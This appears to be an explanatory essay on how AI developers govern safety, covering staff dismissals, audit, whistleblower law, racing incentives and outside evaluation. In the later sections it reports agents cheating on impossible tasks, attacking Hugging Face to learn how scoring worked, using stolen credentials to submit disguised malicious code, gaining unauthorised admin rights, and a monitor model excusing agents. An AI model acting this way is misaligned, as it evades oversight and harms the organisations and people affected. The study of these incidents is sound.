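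In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, moved the members to other jobs and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says the team still exists.

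Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern of technology companies responding to internal critics by dissolving their team and declaring its work everyone's responsibility. This can be sensible, since safety specialists who sit with engineers learn about problems sooner, but the specialists may then report to a manager whose job is to ship the product. OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams could not block a release, so closing them removed people who might object but did not remove a veto. Breaking up the preparedness team would matter more, because that team assesses the most dangerous capabilities.

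People who leave an organisation can still object from outside. Hirschman pointed out that a former official still has to live under the government's policies, and so has a reason to keep arguing. The same is true of anyone who leaves an AI company because of a danger to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Zvi considers him the tipping point for the public objections that followed, including David Robinson's attack on OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development within days of Coxon's resignation, although the summer's breaches had given him plenty of other reasons. A resignation like this can change an industry's public position, but the company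 still loses someone who could have objected to its next model from inside.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was his job.

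According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages to him to disappear. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control.

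OpenAI dismissed the researchers, but its reason for doing so is uncertain. A company can legitimately punish someone for leaking a design, even if that person has also raised safety concerns, and OpenAI has reason to worry about insiders. Twelve days after the dismissals, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. But The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that the company has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing the details. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a similar dispute in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for a leak and he said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers.

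The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Employees who remember that post may conclude that the permission had unexplained limits. Wang fears that employees will now be too afraid to tell outside auditors the truth. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing any secrets by stating which rule the three broke and letting an independent person check the evidence.

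### Internal audit and written objections

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI companies adopt the **three lines of defence** model used by banks and other large companies. The first line is the researchers and product teams, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports directly to the board. For example, the second line could dispute an evaluation, and the auditors could check whether anyone had considered the objection.

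In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. He accepts that auditors would slow the work, that senior managers could capture them, and that they might not recognise a bad safety practice. They also would not have the power to block a release or a training run. Their main use would be to give the board information that hasn't passed through the executives it oversees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee mostly lacks such information. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

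Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies should have to record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them up a reporting line separate from the managers responsible for the schedule. The emails in the Times report show why the separate line matters. The two employees objected in writing and were told that the models had to come out on time, so a rule that required only a reply would have changed nothing. If the exchange had gone automatically to the board's safety committee, the executives would have had to defend their answer to people who could overrule them. To keep the number of referrals manageable, a company could limit automatic referral to objections from people who work on the model or its evaluation.

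Employees also need a safe way to reach outside assessors. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, employees the company hasn't approved in advance can contact the assessors, but the assessors must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to more people. Even so, an employee who fears her manager is unlikely to use a channel that alerts the company.

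### What whistleblower law protects

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

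The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may not be covered. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a worry about poor monitoring might not qualify. The law also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may safely tell. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further in one respect, because it can protect someone who speaks to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

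Neither law requires a company to act on a warning. The two employees in the Times report said executives had ignored them but did not describe any punishment, so stronger protection against retaliation would have made little difference.

### Can a distant veto holder know enough?

A serious drawback of giving a veto to somebody outside the management chain is that they may know too little to use it well. A part-time director can't inspect a sandbox or read thousands of transcripts. She will probably approve what the executives recommend if she relies on their summary, and may block a model for a superficial reason if she distrusts it.

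Suppose that one person can veto releases, that 10 of every 100 models are unsafe, and that she blocks 60% of the unsafe models and 20% of the safe ones. She will stop 6 unsafe models and 18 safe ones, so three-quarters of her vetoes will be mistakes. She would still prevent most of the unsafe releases, which could easily justify the delays. But her colleagues would mainly notice the mistakes, and would soon want to limit her power or hide their doubts from her.

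A company can reduce this problem by giving the power to pause and the power to veto to different people. The people running or monitoring an experiment know most about it, so they should be able to pause it without permission. The veto over restarting the experiment or releasing the model should belong to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule and who has her own technical staff to investigate. A pause could lapse after two days unless she confirmed it, which would limit the delay from a false alarm.

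OpenAI has built much of the first part with its 30-minute rule and Control Room, but its chief executive still decides on releases. Staff will also use the power to pause less if they are penalised for it. An engineer who stops an expensive run over a fault that proves harmless has done her job, but if her performance review treats the decision as a mistake, her colleagues will hesitate to stop their own runs.

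## Competition between developers

A pause over a harmless fault costs an engineer's company time, and a rival may use that time to get ahead. Many people in the industry think this pressure explains why safety standards fall, and they call it a race to the bottom. The argument runs as follows:

1. A proper safety review takes time.
2. A company that delays a model loses market position.
3. Its rivals will not wait for it.
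4. Each company therefore reviews its models less carefully than it would like, even if all of them would prefer higher standards.

If this is right, better reporting lines and braver reviewers can do only so much, because a company that improves them will fall behind.

### How well the premises hold

Reviews take time, especially laboratory studies and tests in which human experts attack the model. But some of the most useful precautions, such as monitoring a training run, mainly use computing power and need not delay the work much. Skipping a check can also waste more time than it saves. OpenAI, for example, twice interrupted its training after its models escaped.

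How much a developer loses by delaying a release is harder to judge. Inc. Russia points out that a developer that releases late can lose customers and its technical lead, particularly if competitors keep launching stronger models. Customers who can easily switch supplier can also switch back, so this loss may be temporary. It is more likely to last if developers use each model to build the next, because a company that finishes a strong model six weeks early can also start on its successor early. The pressure to hurry is therefore greatest for models that speed up AI research, which are among the most dangerous.

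Caution can also be an advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but thinks even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate". Anthropic is also racing to build more capable models, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and thezvi doubts that the mechanism's benefits outweigh this effect.

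Some developers keep releasing models while their rivals delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's proposals, notes that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. During those weeks, OpenAI was holding back a model and Anthropic postponed training its next one. Google's models may still have passed a careful review. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without a binding agreement, so competition does not stop every company from waiting.

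### A game between two companies

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much a company gains by rushing. Suppose that two companies, A and B, each decide whether to review a model carefully or rush it out, with these invented payoffs:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

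If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better for A by one point whatever B does, which makes it a **dominant strategy**. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, when they would each get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by rushing.

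If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that rushes, a lone rusher gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both rush, each gets −1, and either could get 0 by being careful instead, so being careful is now the dominant strategy. Any expected penalty above 1 would have this effect, so a regulator with a penalty of 2 would have to catch more than half of the companies that rush. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably far too small to change a decision about a frontier model.

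Accidents can change the game even without a regulator. Suppose a company that rushes while its rival is careful gets only 2, because its models cause accidents and its customers leave for the rival. If both companies rush, they still get 1 each, since customers have nowhere better to go. Each company now does best by copying the other. If its rival is careful, a company gets 3 by being careful too, instead of 2 by rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful.

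Suppose A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 3*p* if it is careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it rushes, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. If A and B can credibly assure each other that they will be careful, that is enough to make both careful without fines.

Developers' statements suggest they are at least partly in this second situation. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The Hugging Face breach also made rushing less attractive, because OpenAI received subpoenas and lost weeks of training. However, a much worse failure would mostly harm people outside the company, and a company has less reason to prevent harm that falls on others. The prisoner's dilemma probably describes that kind of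 risk better.

There are also more than two developers, and they make these decisions repeatedly. Repetition discourages rushing, because a company that rushes one review can expect its rivals to rush theirs later. But this works only if rivals can tell that the company rushed, and outsiders see little of how a developer reviews its models.

### Why knowing about rivals can be dangerous

The two-company game leaves out how far ahead each company is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in a model of *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster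 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. In exchange, it adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

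*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and the same values, the chance of disaster is 60%. Less enmity (a lower *e*) makes the race safer. So does a larger *μ*, because skill then matters more than taking risks.

The most surprising result concerns information. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

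| What each team knows | High enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In one model of competition between AI developers, a team that knows it is weak tries to make up for this by taking fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability take less risk than teams that know only their own.

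These percentages aren't estimates of any real danger. The model has one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas several AI companies can prosper at once, and OpenAI's breach happened during testing, before anyone had won. The model is useful for its mechanism, in which the leader takes the greatest risks when its lead is narrow and visible. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

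Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement, and that an agreement could take them out of the race altogether, so they don't conclude that developers should simply keep secrets. Their model has no way for teams to check one another's precautions. Publishing information about capability alone may make a race worse, but it could also help companies enforce a shared limit.

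### Evidence of commercial pressure

Competitive pressure was visible well before the breach. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had up to six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but automation can't replace the time an expert needs to notice something unexpected. The best evidence of the pressure is still the reply OpenAI's executives gave to the two employees who warned them about monitoring.

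Rivalry also affects what researchers work on. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had solved it. This shows that the companies watch each other closely, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped a safety check to catch up.

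Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own filing within about ten days. Around the same time, each published an article saying that the world might need a way to slow AI development. Anthropic went public in November.

A stock market listing gives a company another reason to keep going, because it has to explain any delay to investors who bought shares expecting growth. It also makes the company more open about danger, because hiding serious risks from investors can get it into legal trouble. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, disclosed that the company considered its threshold for automated research to have been met. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares first fell below their offer price on 24 November, the day a report appeared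 about its employees' fears. One morning's trading has too many possible causes to show that the report caused the fall.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers will find a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Axios they fear executives will put profits before safety.

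Axios's two dozen sources are a lot for a report of this kind, but their fear is a prediction about what executives will do. Axios doesn't describe a particular model that OpenAI or Anthropic released against its staff's advice. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us".

Some of the people Axios interviewed favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. This would remove the pressure of a launch date. However, a company could still use its best model to speed up its research, and would want to do so before its competitors. The companies would still be racing, and outsiders could see less of it. Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

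### What the pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back in 2026, which is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* record that summer's pauses. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards.

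| | What the company held back | What came before | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach | No figure published |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments for several weeks | The discovery that Claude had attacked real organisations | No figure published |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | An agent's escape to a public chatbot | "Real competitive cost", according to OpenAI |
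| OpenAI, October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Lost sales, of unknown size |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei | "Very substantial", according to Amodei |

None of these sacrifices comes with a figure, and each company has an interest in making its own sound large, but they were probably real. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also transferred more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

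The August and September pauses were reactive. OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped. A process that worked well would have acted on the employees' warning.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working process, because a test found a problem and OpenAI withheld the model from the public before it could do harm there. Anthropic's November delay may be better evidence still. Amodei says that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But both decisions followed a summer of close attention from the public, politicians and the companies' own staff, so they don't show what either company would have done without that attention.

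The two-company game suggests that a public incident makes rushing more expensive for a while, so even a company that cares only about profit may become careful. If profit is the only reason for the caution, it will fade as people forget the breach. A stronger sign of lasting change would be a costly delay in 2028 over a problem that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Proposals to slow down together

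In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry has to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had agreed that development should slow down, according to Hindustan Times. Google's autumn launches show that such an agreement settles little when nobody has defined "slower".

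In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A lower score means better predictions, and researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a score that none of them would go below until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone for going lower is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

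The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's own code. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Competitors can see from these figures where OpenAI stands, a drawback Pachocki accepted in order to start a discussion. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such disclosure usually makes a race more dangerous unless it leads to an agreement.

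A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between the two models, which came almost three years apart. The models became far more capable in that time, mostly because of later stages of training and because they learned to reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity score, and he wants to use other measurements as well.

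Companies also calculate perplexity scores on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI doesn't consider different developers' scores directly comparable. Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. A METR colleague, speaking personally, preferred limiting perplexity to limiting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Each company could at least report how quickly its own score was falling.

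The larger gaps are political. Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't specify who would verify compliance. thezvi writes that Anthropic prefers to measure capabilities directly but hasn't named a concrete alternative. If two companies say they want a limit but can't agree on how to measure it, neither can be confident that the other is respecting it.

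By the end of November both companies wanted more than informal promises. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared standards so that progress could continue without putting cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Amodei went further and asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments before training and internal use, let officials or authorised testers block a dangerous model, and impose a waiting period before a new model could help to build its successor. In the two-company game, OpenAI's shared standards would mainly provide assurance, while Amodei's law would add a penalty.

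### Objections to a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. His example shows that one company can wait when it finds a problem, but the worry remains that competitors won't.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Tom's Hardware reports that he thinks laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down, and that companies can already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. Liability penalises rushing, so Huang's position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds. But liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to compensate for it, which makes it a poor deterrent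 for a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Huang also has a commercial interest, since a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

Donald Trump's administration argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Trump said people calling for limits were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes as relying on self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, so it adds no penalty for breaking it. It could give each company some assurance if outside auditors reported how carefully the others were working.

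Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the people offering to slow it down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, which is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, as Amodei's November proposal would do. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, then objected that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports the opposite complaint from Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control.

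No binding limit on the pace of development was in force at the start of December 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts that the new Democratic majority in Congress will revive the debate and may clash with Trump.

Chinese competition is the hardest problem for any American limit on AI developers. A waiting period that applied to every American developer would not put any of them behind the others, but it could shrink their lead over Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, and he has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the whole wait became a delay, the wait for a single model would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working without the new model's help. Even so, American companies could accept several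 such waits in a row only if they were willing to lose the lead or had good reason to believe that Chinese developers were slowing down too.

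## What outside evaluators can and cannot correct

A shared limit on AI development works only if each company can check that the others respect it. No developer will let a rival read its records, but it might show them to an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator can also spot problems that a company's own staff no longer notice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for external testing.

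Outsiders are most useful when insiders have made honest mistakes. Reviewers who accepted an anomaly in the last four models tend to compare the fifth with the fourth, while a newcomer can compare it with the original standard. Someone who interviews several teams can pass a warning from one team to another, or past their managers to the board. An outsider can also attack a company's monitoring to find out what it misses. Sometimes a request for records is enough to uncover a problem, as when Anthropic found the fourth of its attacks on real organisations while collecting material for METR.

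Outsiders can do much less when leaders understand a warning and reject it. Two employees had already told OpenAI's executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models, and an outside adviser would have repeated the warning. An adviser who can't stop the work or inform the public has no more power than those employees had. She can relieve the pressure of competition only by assuring each company that its rivals are being careful too.

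### Five conditions

An outside evaluator needs:

- **access** to the systems, records and people that the answer depends on, including the right to choose which of them to examine;
- **time** to follow up what she finds, early enough for the answer to affect a decision;
- **expertise**, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a problem that nobody has pointed out;
- **financial independence**, so that her income doesn't depend on whether the company likes the result;
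- **freedom to publish** what she found, and what she couldn't check, without the company's consent.

Access, time and expertise limit what evaluators can discover, while money and publication affect whether they report it and whether anyone should believe them. Publication matters most when a company would rather not act, since one that wants to fix its faults can benefit even from a confidential review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company didn't need a public report to start fixing them.

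### Why access can cost independence

Anyone who tests a released product can publish the results freely but sees only what other customers see. Seeing more requires the company's consent, and the company can decline to invite the evaluator again. A developer that volunteers for an outside evaluation or pays for one controls the terms, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluations usually happen in one of these two ways.

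This can bias even an honest evaluator. Suppose she expects to carry out ten more reviews at a company, and thinks one harsh paragraph would add five percentage points to the chance of losing them all. Publishing it would therefore mean half a review fewer on average. If she believes half a review would do more for safety than the paragraph, she will leave the paragraph out, and she may be right each time. But after many such decisions her reports will be more favourable than her opinions, and readers won't know by how much.

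A legal right of entry would remove much of this conflict, because the company could no longer revoke evaluators' access. Without that right, evaluators have to negotiate each improvement in their terms.

### Tests before release

Most outside evaluators test a model through an online interface shortly before its release. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June (METR, 2026), is typical. OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up.

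A test in which evaluators only send tasks to a model measures the model and reveals little about the company. The evaluators never see the sandbox, the alerts or the staff who respond to them, so they can't tell whether anyone is monitoring the model. On the day METR published the results of such a test, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator rights over the company's internal software store.

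### The Frontier Risk Report

Earlier in the year, METR had tried assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR examined whether agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

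METR published this in May 2026, about eight weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It was a good general warning, but the assessment period had ended on 16 March, before OpenAI's agents started their first message board on 12 May. A periodic review can miss a problem because it arises between reviews. METR tentatively planned its next review for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR rightly considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they still had a good deal of control over its contents. They could remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main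 assessment. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices.

The condition most likely to mislead readers allowed any company to leave silently before it approved the use of its private information. Suppose ten companies join an exercise, two have serious problems, and one of those two withdraws. The published report covers nine companies, one with a serious problem, so the rate looks like 11% when it is 20%. Companies may well refuse to take part without this option, but an evaluator could make the report less misleading by announcing how many companies had started.

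### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was deeper and much narrower. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI admitted them for two days at the end of July, then invited them back for two more visits in August, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

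The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had nearly 1,200 more, partly overlapping with the first set, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good way to check whether a company has handed over everything, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

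The outside evaluators had no access to the model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

The outside evaluators' most useful finding for OpenAI concerned its choice of test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked in the permitted way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and eventually attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. A developer can reduce this danger by removing impossible tasks, which is much easier than making a model honest.

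The investigators learned far less about OpenAI itself. The company limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore didn't cover May, when an internal team saw the message board, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. As a result, the investigators couldn't examine why on-call staff let the run continue in June or why managers restarted the tests in July.

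OpenAI could remove any private information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The confidential version contained more than 100 excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. According to the report, nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes a redaction. The investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

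### An OpenAI model as the investigators' reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material and write more than 1,000 pages of analysis. This was an awkward choice because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers.

The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not explicitly describe this as deceptive. A second copy of the model suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. In another case, the model left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

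The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the model for much of the rest. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Anthropic had a similar problem when a monitor based on one of its models accepted Mythos 5's excuses. A model from another developer might not share these weaknesses, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to give its confidential transcripts to a competitor's software.

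### How independent was it?

Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. That is a good reason not to treat the METR and Redwood report as approval of OpenAI's safety process, which the investigators had no permission to assess. It is a weaker reason to distrust their account of the agents, because they had the original transcripts, tested whether the set was complete and reported findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

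The best reply to the critics is that no law obliged OpenAI to give outsiders access. If it had refused, the public would have had only the company's account of the agents' behaviour. thezvi makes the same point about the assessors OpenAI engaged in November, welcoming them but insisting that they fall short of what the company had promised. But if evaluators depend on a company's goodwill, the public will tend to learn most about the companies most willing to be examined.

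The table compares the three kinds of evaluation by the five conditions.

| | Short test before release | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, through an online interface | Internal models and private information that the companies supplied | About 1,300 transcripts, 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers |
| Time | Sometimes only days | A one-month assessment period | Six days on site |
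| Expertise | Specialists in testing models | The same kind of specialists, covering four companies | Three specialists, who relied on AI to read most of the records |
| Financial independence | No fee, under METR's usual policy | No fee, under the same policy | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models |
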